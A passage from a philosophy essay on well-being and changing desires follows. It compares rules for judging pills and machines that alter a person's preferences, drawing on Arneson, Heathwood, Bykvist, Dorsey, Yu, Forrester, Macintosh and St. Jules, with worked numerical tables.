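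The birthday case is also unlike a pill that removes someone's love for his wife. Most people want to hear a kind of music only if they will still like it when they hear it. Other desires don't depend on whether the person will still have them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in the future, even if one has by then become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. If Arneson's love for Sam is like that, he still has an objection to losing the marriage even though he will soon stop caring, whereas the man with the new taste in music has no objection left. This explains why replacing an attachment seems worse than replacing a taste, but it doesn't show that the person who loses the attachment is worse off.

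Another proposal is to count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed and rational, hoping that these never change. Heathwood complains that desire theorists bring in such ideal desires to solve every objection. Even a fully informed person can coherently change what she wants for its own sake. Full information would settle some cases. Someone who wants to marry only if he will like being married loses interest once he learns that he won't. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to marry even if he knows he would come to dislike it. The complacency pill would also work on a well-informed person, so her ideal desires before taking it could differ from her ideal desires afterwards.

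### Letting each self judge only its own life

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes a case that reverses the evening with *King Lear*. A man considering marriage knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single. Bykvist explains in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that marriage would make the man a perfectionist whom no marriage could satisfy, while single life would leave him with easier standards. On the actual-world view, whichever option he chooses, the other would have been better. The view also can't help him decide, because he would need to know what he is going to do before he could work out what is best for him, and there would then be nothing left to decide.

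Bykvist considers tying the word "actual" to the world as it really is, so that your real desires measure even the lives you never lead. The verdict then no longer changes with the choice. But this rule cannot compare two lives that a child might have had if the child was never conceived, because that child has no actual desires. It also makes your welfare depend on the desires of someone you might barely recognise. If you became an academic but could have been a folk fiddler in Sweden, the academic's desires would decide how well the fiddler's life would have gone, however different the two might be.

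His own rule resembles the same-world view but leaves out preferences between lives. We compare how much the person would favour each life if she were leading it, and ignore her attitude in one life towards the other. He thinks Bricker seems to suggest a similar principle. To favour a life is to have a positive attitude to it, such as gladness or enthusiasm, which is more than preferring it to something worse. Someone may prefer not having a headache to having one and still feel nothing about not having one.

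The difference from Parfit's view appears when a person would prefer the same life whichever of the two she led. For example, a woman is deciding whether to leave her village, and scores represent how she would feel about each life.

| | How she feels about village life | How she feels about city life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays in the village | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves to the city | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer village life in either place. But if she stays in the village she will be indifferent to her life, and if she moves to the city she will be pleased with it, though she will think the village would have been better still. Bykvist compares her 0 in the village with her 6 in the city and concludes that the city is better for her. The village would be better under the rule that a life is better if one would prefer it whichever life one led. Parfit relied on that kind of preference to explain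 why the drug makes his addict worse off. On Bykvist's rule, the addict's steady preference for a life without the drug doesn't show that she is worse off. We need to know whether she would favour her life as an addict less than she would have favoured her life without the drug.

This is a serious drawback, because it seems strange to tell someone that a life is better for her when she would prefer the other one whichever she led. But rules that use only comparisons between lives have worse results. Suppose a man would detest both of two lives equally if he led the first, and love both equally if he led the second. He has no preference between them in either case, so these rules imply that the lives are equally good for him, even though he would hate leading the first and love leading the second.

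Comparisons can also go in a circle. Suppose a philosopher would rank fiddling first, then philosophy, then farming; a farmer would rank philosophy first, then farming, then fiddling; and a fiddler would rank farming first, then fiddling, then philosophy. If one person could take up any of these careers and would come to have the matching preferences, we could compare each pair of careers by the preferences she would have in those two. Philosophy is then better for her than farming, farming is better than fiddling, and fiddling is better than philosophy. Each ranking is consistent, but together they leave her with no best career.

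A compromise would be to give weight to both your old desires and your new ones. If we average the scores for the billionaire's offer, the old life gets (60 + 5) ÷ 2 = 32.5 and the Brand-New Life gets (−40 + 90) ÷ 2 = 25, so you should decline. People who dislike Heathwood's conclusion may welcome this result. But if we count the desires of every self you might have been, a third self can reverse it. Suppose you might also have become a monk, who would score the old life at −50 and the Brand-New Life at 50. The averages are then 5 and about 33, so the offer is good for you. The monk's desires don't seem relevant, since you aren't a monk in either life. Averaging also fails for the man who would hate one life and love the other, because it makes them equally good for him.

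Bykvist's rule and the same-world view both require us to compare the strength of different possible selves' attitudes. If we doubled the scale for your old desires, your old life would score 120 by those desires and beat the Brand-New Life's 90. Bykvist replies that we already make such comparisons, as when we say that one person loves her partner more than another person loves his. Indifference also gives the scale a natural zero, so we can at least say that a life someone would favour is better than one she would dislike. In Heathwood's case you would favour either life, so the verdict depends on how strongly you would favour each, which is harder to judge.

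| Rule | Verdict on the Brand-New Life | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same-world view | Better than the old life, 90 to 60 | Makes losing everyone you love a gain if you would want the new life enough |
| Actual-world view | Worse if you decline; better if you accept | Makes the better life depend on which one you choose |
| Desires at the time of the offer | Worse, −40 to 60 | Measures later years by desires you no longer have |
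| Average of old and new desires | Worse, 25 to 32.5 | Lets the views of a self you never become reduce the value of a life you would love |
| What you would prefer either way | None, because your preference reverses | Can go in a circle when there are three or more lives |

### Arneson's pill and lives that can't be compared

Unlike Heathwood's billionaire, Arneson's pill leaves everyone where they are. Sam is still there the next morning, but Arneson no longer wants to be with him. St. Jules later replaced the sermons and television with science, but even in Arneson's original version the pill fulfils more of his desires over his lifetime. On the same-world view, he therefore gains by taking it. On the actual-world view, the pill is worse for him if he refuses it and better for him if he takes it.

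Arneson's verdict that we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who takes such a pill by accident concerns only the friend's welfare. We may still grieve for his wife, or for ourselves because we have lost a friend who shared our interests. The verdict could mean that the two lives are equally good. But suppose the pill also cured the friend's hay fever, which he had always wanted to be rid of. If the lives were otherwise equal, we should be glad on balance that he took the pill. That seems too quick, because a cure for hay fever is too minor to settle our doubt about which life is better. Perhaps the lives are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A slightly better version of the new life could then still be incomparable with the old one.

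If desires set the standard for a life, as a desire theorist holds, then a person whose basic desires have all changed has two standards and no further standard for choosing between them. This is close to a theory Parfit rejected, on which neither of two evenings is better if the person would prefer each one while living it. His objection applies here too. If the friend was barely content before and would be passionately happy with every part of his new life, it is hard to believe that we couldn't say whether he had gained.

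A large change of desire doesn't always make two lives incomparable. A woman who recovers from a severe depression may want almost nothing that she wanted when she was ill, and her friends are right to be glad for her. They can say that she suffered before, or that she had wanted to recover all along. Children also lose nearly all their early desires as they grow up, without having wanted to, and we don't doubt that a contented adult is better off than she would have been as a lifelong toddler. Two lives are most plausibly incomparable when both are good, the person was attached to the old one, and the new one is only moderately better. Arneson's friend may be such a case.

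This answer implies that a pill can take away someone's marriage and vocation without making him worse off. If an enemy put it in the friend's coffee, the friend could still complain that nobody had asked him, but not that the pill had made him worse off. Many people will find that hard to accept, and the same-world view even harder, since it implies that the enemy made him better off.

### Rawls's bare persons

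In a 1982 discussion of how a just society should compare its citizens' circumstances, Rawls objected to ranking lives with very different aims on a single scale of satisfaction. He thought a shared ranking would treat people as "bare persons", who are ready to take up any new convictions and abandon any attachments and loyalties whenever doing so would make them more satisfied. Being satisfied is the only aim that makes such people who they are. If they used this ranking, Arneson would have to regard Sam as one way of getting a high score when considering his pill, and you would have to regard your oldest friends the same way when considering the billionaire's offer.

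The same-world view doesn't by itself require this attitude. Heathwood accepts that he would be better off in the Brand-New Life, and he would still turn it down. A woman wholly devoted to her children can agree that her life might have gone better for her if she had never had them and had wanted a career at sea instead. Agreeing doesn't make her willing to exchange one life for the other. Rawls's complaint has more force against a society that uses the ranking to decide what to do for people. An official who goes by satisfaction alone would have a reason to offer citizens the complacency pill instead of helping them with what they care about.

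Some people also accept being bare persons, who regard even their strongest attachments as the result of where they were born and whom they happened to meet, and would willingly acquire others if those brought a more satisfying life. They need not be shallow, because they can be loyal to their friends for as long as they care about them. If such a person takes the pill, it is hard to say that she has betrayed her own aims, since she always wanted a more satisfying life. On the actual-world view, the pill may then be a gain for her and a loss for Arneson, even if it has the same effect on both. But her willingness is no reason to think that everyone else shares her aim, and a public ranking would apply to them too.

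### New likings and new desires

Imagine an aesthete who loves opera and fine wine and detests Britney Spears's songs. A scientist offers to rewire him so that he would enjoy listening to them for hours. He finds the prospect abhorrent, even when the scientist assures him that he would enjoy himself more than he does now. Like Heathwood's diner, he doesn't want something he would love. But the diner has no objection to liking the new food, whereas the aesthete would hate to become someone who likes those songs.

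The scientist would change what the aesthete likes, and a new liking seems to count for more than a new desire. Someone who acquires a liking enjoys himself whenever he gets what he likes, but someone who acquires a desire may fulfil it without feeling anything or even knowing that he has fulfilled it. In later work Parfit also held that likings, unlike desires, are not responses to reasons. We can have a reason to want to like good wine, if liking it would give us more enjoyment, but the liking itself is just a fact about us. If that is true of music, the aesthete can't claim that his new enjoyment would be a mistake. He would only have different tastes, and the question would be how much enjoyment they gave him.

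This is convincing about hot baths, but enjoying an opera usually involves admiring it, and not all music deserves admiration. So it matters what the scientist's rewiring changes. Perhaps the aesthete will enjoy the songs but still think they are poor. His enjoyment is then like the pleasure of a hot bath, and nobody thinks a bath is bad for someone because it lacks artistic merit. He may be embarrassed, and for a Preference-Hedonist it matters whether he wants the experience to stop. If the embarrassment is slight, the extra pleasure seems to do him some good.

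Alternatively, the scientist may change his judgement too, and come to think the songs are masterpieces. If they aren't, he has gained pleasure and lost some of his understanding of music. An objective list theorist can count that loss even though he no longer notices it. In the appendix, Parfit includes aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly among his examples of things that might be bad for people. On such a list, the new pleasure might itself make the scientist's life worse. A hedonist would reply that the error matters only if it spoils the scientist's enjoyment.

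If the rewiring also destroyed his love of opera, the aesthete would face Arneson's choice on a smaller scale. Counting only the new pleasure would then undervalue his old life, because he would lose real pleasures as well as his standards. His present contempt for the songs is a poor guide to how much he would enjoy them. It is better evidence of what he would lose, since it comes partly from having learned to hear what opera does well.

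## Whether self-interest gives a reason to change one's desires

On Dale Dorsey's view, even if the aesthete would be better off after the scientist rewired him, it doesn't follow that he has a reason of self-interest, which philosophers call a prudential reason, to agree. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018, in print 2019), Dorsey imagines Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has the skill and the training, and only the last set of tests remains. Instead of taking the tests, she could take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to be a highly regarded pilot who never leaves the Earth.

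Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, adds that Faith would pass the tests, that she has no desire at present to be a pilot, and that the pill would replace her ambition with a new desire of exactly the same strength. Desire theory then seems to lead to a surprising conclusion:

1. A person's welfare depends on which of her desires come true and how strong they are.
2. The strength of her prudential reason to do something depends on how well off she would be if she did it.
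3. Faith would be equally well off as an astronaut and as a pilot who had taken the pill.
4. Therefore she has as much prudential reason to take the pill as to take the tests.

Yu calls this the problem of prudential neutrality. Both Yu and Dorsey find it natural to think that Faith should take the tests for her own sake.

Some quick ways to avoid the conclusion fail. People usually have a practical reason not to rely on changing their desires, because doing so is hard, but Faith's pill is certain to work. A desire theorist can't appeal to the idea that going into space is a greater achievement than flying aircraft, and Dorsey thinks the conclusion would be just as odd if the two careers were equally worthwhile. Counting only ideal desires doesn't help either, because Faith's pill could change those as easily as the complacency pill could.

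### Dorsey's separation of reasons from welfare

Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, so he rejects the link between reasons and welfare in premise 2. In his 2021 book *A Theory of Prudence* he calls this link Scoreism, because it bases a person's reasons on her "welfare score", which is how well off she is overall. He sees nothing valuable in a score, which is only a number, and thinks prudential reasons come from the particular things that are good for a person.

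To identify those things, Dorsey uses what he calls a prudential ordering, a ranked list of what would benefit a person at a given time. On desire theory, the list contains what she wants, with her strongest desires at the top. Faith's list includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot. The pill would add being a pilot, but Dorsey thinks that someone who adds an item to her list isn't responding to anything that is good for her. He calls such a change "aprudent", meaning that no prudential reason counts for or against it. If Faith takes the pill, her mistake is giving up on becoming an astronaut, which he calls imprudent.

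This solution requires a particular version of desire theory. On one version, the good thing in Faith's future is the combination of being an astronaut and wanting to be one. The pill would give her a combination of the same kind, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the first. Dorsey instead holds that the good thing is simply being an astronaut, and that her desire makes it good for her. According to Yu, Dorsey believes that only this version lets Faith's present desires determine what is on her list.

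Yu objects that people sometimes do have prudential reasons to change what they want. In one of Yu's examples, a man badly wants to be taller but can't grow. If he came to want to be exactly the height he is, he would lose a permanent frustration and gain a fulfilled desire. In another, someone with no musical talent wants to be a violinist, but would be poor and miserable as a musician and happy and secure as an engineer. The first example is harder for Dorsey to explain, because the would-be violinist presumably already wants self-respect and a steady income, so his present desires give him reasons to become an engineer.

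A note in Dorsey's article suggests a reply. Discussing people who have a passing wish for something unattainable, he allows that welfare scores might generate reasons after all, perhaps very weak ones. A weak reason would be enough for the man who wants to be taller, since he loses nothing by changing his desire. It would make no difference to Faith, whose two scores are equal. But suppose the pill would give her ten times as much fulfilled desire as a career in space. If reasons based on scores are weak, Dorsey would have to say that her self-interest still favours the tests, which is much less plausible than his original verdict.

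### Whether thinking longer is like taking a pill

Heathwood (2024) accepts the conclusion that Dorsey wants to avoid. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, he points out that it doesn't help Faith to complain that a score is only a number. On what he calls the Standard View, a person's prudential reasons come from the good things her act would bring about, and each reason is as strong as the corresponding thing is good. This view gives no importance to scores as such, but it still implies that Faith should be neutral.

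Someone who accepts Scoreism can also favour the tests by adopting a different theory of welfare. Henry Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is whatever she would now want if she foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of each choice. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so the future in which she becomes one gets the higher score. But this view also implies that the billionaire's Brand-New Life is bad for you no matter how much you would come to love it.

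To favour the tests, Dorsey needs a rule about which of Faith's lists supply reasons. Heathwood considers several.

| What supplies Faith's reasons | Verdict |
|---|---|
| What is on her list when she chooses | Take the tests |
| What is on any of her past, present or future lists | Take the tests if that is what she will do; take the pill if that is what she will do |
| What would be on one of her lists whichever option she took | Take the tests |

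Dorsey can't judge her choice only by the list she has when she makes it, because he thinks her past and future lists matter just as much. But if all her lists count, taking the pill creates its own justification, since it would put being a pilot on her list for the rest of her life. Dorsey objects that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because someone performs the act. Heathwood therefore takes him to accept the choice-independent rule in the last row.

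Heathwood tests this rule by replacing the pill with further thought. Suppose Faith now prefers to be an astronaut, but if she thought a little longer, a pilot's life would appeal to her in a new way and she would choose it for good. She already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both careers, so she wouldn't be correcting a mistake. As with the pill, one of her options would create a desire and then fulfil it. The choice-independent rule implies that thinking any longer would be imprudent, which is hard to believe.

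Heathwood suspects that Faith's long-standing ambition and the glamour of space also influence our judgement. To remove both influences, he describes Riesen, who must paint his new house white or grey and has never cared about a house's colour before. Riesen now prefers white, would prefer grey if he thought longer, and will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. It doesn't seem to matter whether he chooses now or keeps thinking, but on Dorsey's view he should choose white at once.

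Dorsey could answer that Riesen's preference is too slight to affect his welfare. In his earlier article he suggested that if someone doesn't care whether she satisfies a preference or takes a pill to lose it, the preference doesn't represent her values. That seems true of Riesen but not of Faith, whose ambition matters to her, so the case in which Faith thinks longer is better evidence against Dorsey. Still, reflection differs from the pill because someone who reflects may come to appreciate something about a pilot's life, even if she learns no new facts, whereas the pill would work just as well if there were nothing to appreciate.

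Heathwood's last case avoids this difficulty because drugs cause the change whatever the person decides. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He doesn't now care about the weather, or about whether he will like it later. He should clearly choose Drug C. But living in the cold will be on his list only if he takes Drug C, so the choice-independent rule doesn't count it in the drug's favour.

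Dorsey allows that a person's prudential obligations may be indeterminate when only her own choice settles her future list. That is unattractive in Steven's case, because his choice is easy. Dorsey's suggestion that welfare scores supply weak reasons works better, since nothing counts against Drug C. But he would then have to admit that self-interest can give someone a reason to acquire a desire just because the world will fulfil it.

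### Desires that the story leaves out

Yu keeps both desire theory and the link between reasons and welfare, but denies that Faith would be equally well off. A pilot who had worked for years to become an astronaut would have other desires that the story leaves out. She would probably want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, as a lifelong Boston Red Sox fan wants to go on caring whether the team wins. She would probably also not want a drug to change her mind. People don't worry when they come to love classical music because their friends play it, but most would worry if a drug were the cause. She would also want a meaningful life. Yu follows the philosopher Antti Kauppinen in thinking that such a life involves setting, pursuing and achieving goals. If Faith takes the pill, she gives up her goal at the last minute for no apparent reason.

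Yu supposes that Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and that she has one hidden desire, of strength 3, to keep this ambition. The pill would give her a desire of strength 5 to be a pilot, but would frustrate the hidden desire. An objector can improve the pill by having it also create, and at the same time fulfil, a "counter-desire", here a desire to get rid of her old ambition.

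| Faith's choice | Desires fulfilled | Desires frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5 + 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Pill | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Pill with a counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 + 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Pill with a counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 + 6 | 3 | 8 |

The pill is as good as the tests if the counter-desire is twice as strong as the hidden desire, but not if the two desires are equally strong. Yu accepts that when the counter-desire is twice as strong, prudence is neutral between the pill and the tests. Faith might still have most reason overall to take the tests, because self-respect may require her to take her commitments seriously.

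These totals subtract 3 for a desire that the pill might also remove. If a desire counts only while the person has it, as Heathwood holds, a counter-desire of strength 3 is enough to bring the pill's total to 8. Yu's solution therefore works best against a pill that changes only Faith's career ambitions. It is weaker against one that also makes her glad to have taken it.

Yu thinks neutrality is right if there are no hidden desires. Suppose a small child wants chocolate ice cream. She could have it, or she could come to want vanilla just as much and have that instead, and it doesn't seem to matter which. Yu argues that if Faith had no other relevant desires, her case would be exactly like this, and that we resist the comparison because we can't easily imagine such a person.

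Heathwood would agree about the child. He and Yu disagree about people's dislike of mind-altering pills. Heathwood thinks it distracts readers and biases them against the pill, whereas Yu counts it among Faith's own desires and thinks frustrating it would make her worse off. If Faith does share the dislike, Yu is right to count it, but a reader who only assumes that she shares it is considering a different case.

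### A machine that makes its user want whatever happens

Lowe and Stenberg asked whether a novelist could improve her life by coming to want the experience machine. In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a more extreme case, in which minor brain surgery makes the user want everything that actually happens. She goes back to the real world, where all her desires come true and she enjoys everything. But since she never wants anything to be different, she also loses all motivation to act and becomes lethargic. Desire theory and hedonism both imply that she is better off, but Forrester thinks she clearly isn't.

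Forrester arrives at the idea of the machine by asking how we should evaluate a change of desire. If we judge it by the desires a person had before, almost every change looks bad, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. Adults would then have been wrong to abandon what they wanted as children. If we judge it by the desires the person has afterwards, she should acquire whichever desires are easiest to fulfil, such as a desire to take up woodworking rather than one to go to Mars. The easiest desires to fulfil are for things that are already true, and the machine would give her those.

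A desire theorist might say that a change is rational only if it makes the person's existing desires more coherent, perhaps by removing a conflict between wanting something and wanting not to want it. The machine's sudden and total change would then be irrational. Forrester objects that coherence is too easy to achieve. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Coherence also can't explain why such a large change as a five-year-old's desires turning into an adult's was appropriate.

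Forrester's further objection, which also applies to Dorsey, is that even if incoherence gave someone a reason to stay out of the machine, desire theory would still imply that she would be better off using it. Forrester can't see what a prudential reason could depend on other than welfare, especially for a desire theorist. He therefore keeps the link between prudential reasons and welfare, which Dorsey gives up, and rejects the claim that welfare depends only on the fulfilment and strength of desires.

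Forrester proposes that desires, like fears and beliefs, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and a desire is fitting if its object is desirable for you. What is desirable can vary between individuals, as dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. But it doesn't depend only on what they want. Fulfilling a desire adds more to a person's welfare the more fitting the desire is. The machine's user wants every injustice that occurs and wants nothing ever to change, and Forrester thinks that fulfilling such desires does her little or no good. On this view, we have a prudential reason to change our desires only if the change would lead to more fulfilment after adjusting for fittingness.

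This adjustment may not give the result Forrester wants. Suppose a woman's fulfilled desires in ordinary life have a total strength of 60 and are 90 per cent fitting on average, which gives 60 × 0.9 = 54. The machine might raise the total strength to 500 and reduce the average fittingness to 20 per cent, which gives 500 × 0.2 = 100, so she would be better off with the machine. These numbers are invented, but a machine that makes someone want everything that happens would fulfil an enormous number of her desires, and many would be fitting, because kind and beautiful things happen all the time. To avoid this result, Forrester could count unfitting desires against the user, or follow Parfit in ignoring desires that aren't about her own life.

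Fittingness also doesn't settle what Faith should do. Being a good pilot and being an astronaut both seem desirable, and if they are equally desirable, Forrester's theory too implies that she should be neutral. His theory is better suited to explaining what is wrong with a life of contented lethargy, but Faith's pill wouldn't give her such a life.

### Changing a desire to get what one wants now

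All these arguments concern what would be good for a person after her desires have changed. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, instead argues that it is rational for a person to revise her preferences if having the new ones would do more to satisfy the old ones.

In one of Macintosh's examples, you want as many of another person's marbles as you can get. The owner is tired of defending them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five, because you would then not want to steal more. If you decline, you get none, so your original desire for as many as possible gives you a reason to replace it. Macintosh also discusses a well-known puzzle in which you win a million dollars if, by tonight, you want to drink a nauseating poison tomorrow. You don't have to drink it to collect the money.

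In a harder version of the marbles case, you get five only if you come to hate marbles, and the owner then forces them on you. You would get what you first wanted and wish you hadn't. Macintosh thinks the change is still rational, because your original preferences are all you care about when you choose. The user of the desire machine, by contrast, is delighted with her life but may achieve nothing she cared about before.

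Macintosh has to explain how someone can serve a desire by losing it. He argues that a rational person tries to bring about what she wants and need not expect to be there to appreciate it. People buy life insurance so that their families won't be poor after they die, although they will then have no desires and enjoy no benefit. If it were rational to want only what one will still want when it comes, buying insurance for this purpose would make no sense.

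Macintosh also denies that rationality requires people to give weight to desires they don't yet have. Suppose a man wants to spend all his money on films but expects to wish at fifty that he had saved it for a house. Macintosh argues that if the man let both preferences guide him, he would be choosing as if he preferred films to the house and also the house to films, which is impossible. But the man could judge that his later desire will be stronger and last longer, and give it more weight, as a parent can weigh the conflicting wishes of two children. Macintosh argues better when he asks why it should matter to the man now that he will later get something he doesn't yet care about. Many people do care about their future selves, but the question is whether someone who doesn't is irrational.

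Macintosh thinks Faith should take the tests, because the pill would not help her become an astronaut. But if the selectors rejected candidates who were too eager, she should take a pill that made her less eager. He also distinguishes these pills by their effect on personal identity. He imagines Christ acquiring the vengeful preferences of Dr Strangelove because only a sincere readiness to retaliate will deter an attack and so prevent all harm. Christ remains the same person, because his new preferences developed rationally from his old ones. He might not if someone forcibly wiped and reconditioned his brain. Faith's original pill is harder to classify, because she takes it freely but it serves none of her present aims.

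### Refusing a better life

Faith's futures are equally good on Heathwood's view, so he need only say that either choice would be prudent. The Brand-New Life is a harder case for him. He thinks the new life would be better, so on the Standard View you have more prudential reason to accept the billionaire's offer than to decline it, yet he doesn't think declining would be irrational.

Parfit's position is consistent only if self-interest isn't the sole standard of rationality. According to the Self-Interest Theory, a person always has most reason to do whatever would make her own life go best. If that theory is true, anyone who agrees that the Brand-New Life would be better for her but refuses it is irrational. Parfit argues against the theory at length in the main part of *Reasons and Persons*. One of his arguments is that it treats persons and times differently without a good reason. Under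 the theory, a woman can ask why she should give up her own good for the sake of other people, but not why she should give up what she cares about now for what she will care about later. Parfit thinks the second question is as legitimate as the first. He also holds that it can be just as rational to care about other people, or about doing one's work well, as about one's own interests.

An example from Mark Overvold shows why we need such a view. A father of four sons can't afford to send them to an expensive college, so he arranges his own death to look like an accident and they collect his life insurance. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that the father knows he would otherwise feel guilty from time to time, get over it, and have a long and fairly satisfying life. Like the person who diverts the runaway trolley, he prefers the outcome that is worse for him. We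 may think his decision is wrong, but the Self-Interest Theory implies that it is irrational just because he would be better off alive.

Refusing the Brand-New Life needn't benefit anyone else, since we can suppose that your friends would take their own pill and stop missing you. Your reason for refusing is then your attachment to these particular people and this work. On the Self-Interest Theory, an attachment matters to your choice only through its effect on your welfare, so you should exchange it for any other that would make you better off, as Rawls's bare persons would. If Parfit is right, your attachment can give you a reason to keep your friends even though you would be better off with new ones.

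Not every refusal is rational, however. A man attached to an old grudge might refuse a pill that would remove it, but his attachment seems a poor reason to stay angry. Parfit allows that some desires are irrational and give us no reason to act on them. Heathwood's position therefore also requires that loving one's friends and work differs from nursing a grudge, which few people would deny.

Macintosh's view is less permissive than Heathwood's. If rationality means advancing your present preferences, it would be irrational to accept the billionaire's offer when you prefer your present life. Heathwood can allow that either choice is rational. He can also agree with Dorsey that Faith has good reason to take the tests, because she has wanted for years to be an astronaut. He would deny only that her own good requires her to take them.

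## Views that give no credit for creating satisfied desires

Heathwood would refuse the Brand-New Life, though he admits it would be better for him. St. Jules does not concede this about Arneson's pill. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (July 2024), he claims that taking the pill could be worse for Arneson if Arneson would rather keep Sam, his friends and his work, even though it would raise Arneson's well-being on every measure based on his own attitudes.

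This stipulation rules out two ways of defending the refusal. Yu gave Faith a hidden desire to keep her ambition, and Parfit gave his addict a preference about her life as a whole. If Arneson has desires like these, St. Jules has already counted them, and the pill still brings a net gain. He concludes that we shouldn't simply add up all the attitudes. If an attitude exists only because of the pill, its strength shouldn't make up for the loss of what Arneson already cared about.

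St. Jules doesn't object to every such pill. Arneson could reasonably take it if he cared more about being satisfied than about all his particular attachments. And if, without a pill, someone would suffer terribly or wish she had never been born, her own attitudes favour taking it.

### Making desires satisfied and making satisfied desires

In *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), Brian Barry drew the distinction that St. Jules relies on. He was answering Rawls's complaint that a morality based on satisfying desires requires us to become bare persons. Barry thought the complaint assumed that the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Perhaps the only good is the satisfaction of the desires I actually have, so I gain nothing by exchanging them for easier ones. On this view, we should be in favour of making desires satisfied but neutral about making satisfied desires.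 Barry was adapting Jan Narveson's slogan about population, "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

St. Jules calls a theory of this kind a preference-affecting view, applies it to attitudes of every sort, and cites a 1996 work by Bykvist as a source. The philosopher Christoph Fehige gives a simple case for such a view. He imagines painting a tree near Sydney Opera House red and drugging Kate so that she wishes it were red, and he asks whether this does her a favour. It seems not to, although a desire theorist might say painting the tree would benefit someone who had always wanted a red tree there.

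In a follow-up essay, St. Jules describes a new attitude that is much more admirable than Kate's. A boy's parents die, and a woman who would otherwise never have met him adopts him and comes to love him. Her love is a good thing in her life, but because she loves him, she wishes for his sake that his parents had lived. It would therefore be strange to count her love, on her behalf, as a point in favour of their deaths. A hedonist could answer that her life may still have gone better because of the boy, since what she prefers for his sake doesn't determine what is good for her.

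### One pill under three rules

Suppose Arneson's attachments have a total strength of 60 and the pill would give him a desire for knowledge of strength 150. If he refuses the pill, his attachments are fulfilled and he scores 60. If he takes it, we subtract 60 for the attachments and add 150 for the new desire, so he scores 90. Taking the pill is therefore better on a theory that adds up everything. If the new desire earns no credit, taking the pill scores −60 and refusing is better.

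Preference-affecting views differ in which preferences they count, as a more complicated pill shows. Suppose mountain biking will ruin Arneson's knees. He doesn't care about this yet, but after sixty he will badly want to be free of pain, whether or not he has taken the pill. If he takes it, he will give up biking and spare his knees, but the pill will also make him long to understand mathematics that will always be too hard for him.

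| Preference | When it exists | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep Sam, his friends and his work | Now | +60 | −60 |
| To be free of pain after sixty | Later, whatever he chooses | −70 | +70 |
| To know more about the world | Only if he takes the pill | None | +150 |
| To understand the mathematics | Only if he takes the pill | None | −30 |

| What counts | Without the pill | With the pill | Better choice |
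|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference, in full | −10 | 130 | Take it |
| Only preferences that exist now | 60 | −60 | Refuse |
| Only preferences that exist whatever he chooses | −10 | 10 | Take it |
| All preferences, without credit for new satisfied ones | −10 | −20 | Refuse |

A rule that counts only present preferences implies that protecting Arneson's knees does him no good, just because he doesn't care about them yet. Its verdict on the pill also changes the day after he takes it, because his present preferences are then the new ones, so the rule implies that taking it was good for him.

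Counting only the preferences that will exist whatever he chooses handles the knees example but not the mathematics one, because it ignores any longing that only the pill could cause, however strong and hopeless. The rule also gives different people different answers. Suppose an enemy is about to drug Arneson and you can't prevent it. His new desires will exist whatever you do, so by this rule you should count them when deciding whether to buy him books, but the enemy should not count them when deciding whether to drug him. That may be sensible advice for each of you, but how well Arneson's life goes shouldn't depend on who is assessing it.

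St. Jules rejects both of these rules. He favours counting all the attitudes that come to exist, without treating the creation of more satisfied ones as a gain. This leaves open whether new satisfactions can cancel new frustrations. If they can, the two desires that exist only because of the pill together contribute the lower of 150 − 30 and zero, which is zero, so the pill scores 10 and beats refusing. If they can't, one hopeless longing counts in full against the pill, even though the pill otherwise makes Arneson very happy.

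A compromise would be to add a preference-affecting score to the ordinary total. If the simpler pill creates a new desire of strength N, refusing it scores 60 + 60 = 120, and taking it scores −60 + (−60 + N) = N − 120. Taking the pill is better only if N is more than 240, compared with 120 on the ordinary total alone. St. Jules objects that even this compromise imposes other people's concerns on Arneson, since a large enough gain could still outweigh everything he loves. A commenter on his essay liked the compromise and defended the higher threshold, arguing that the more someone's values are altered, the less the future person is the same person, so the gain has to be large enough to make up for this partial loss of self.

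### Why the pill is a harder problem for utilitarians

Unlike Heathwood, preference utilitarians must say whether it is right to bring about a new life as well as whether that life is better. They hold that an action is right if it produces the greatest total satisfaction of preferences, so they count Arneson's objection to the pill as only one more preference in the total.

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that this theory is neutral between changing the world to fit people's preferences and changing their preferences to fit the world. We could give a starving man food or try to make him want to die. Zinke thinks changing someone's preferences is sometimes right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the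 sea and the other the mountains, a friend could help by changing what one of them wants.

But Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she longs for it to be even. Forrester's desire machine would do much the same to its user. Zinke adds that a preference utilitarian would have a duty to plug in everyone else too.

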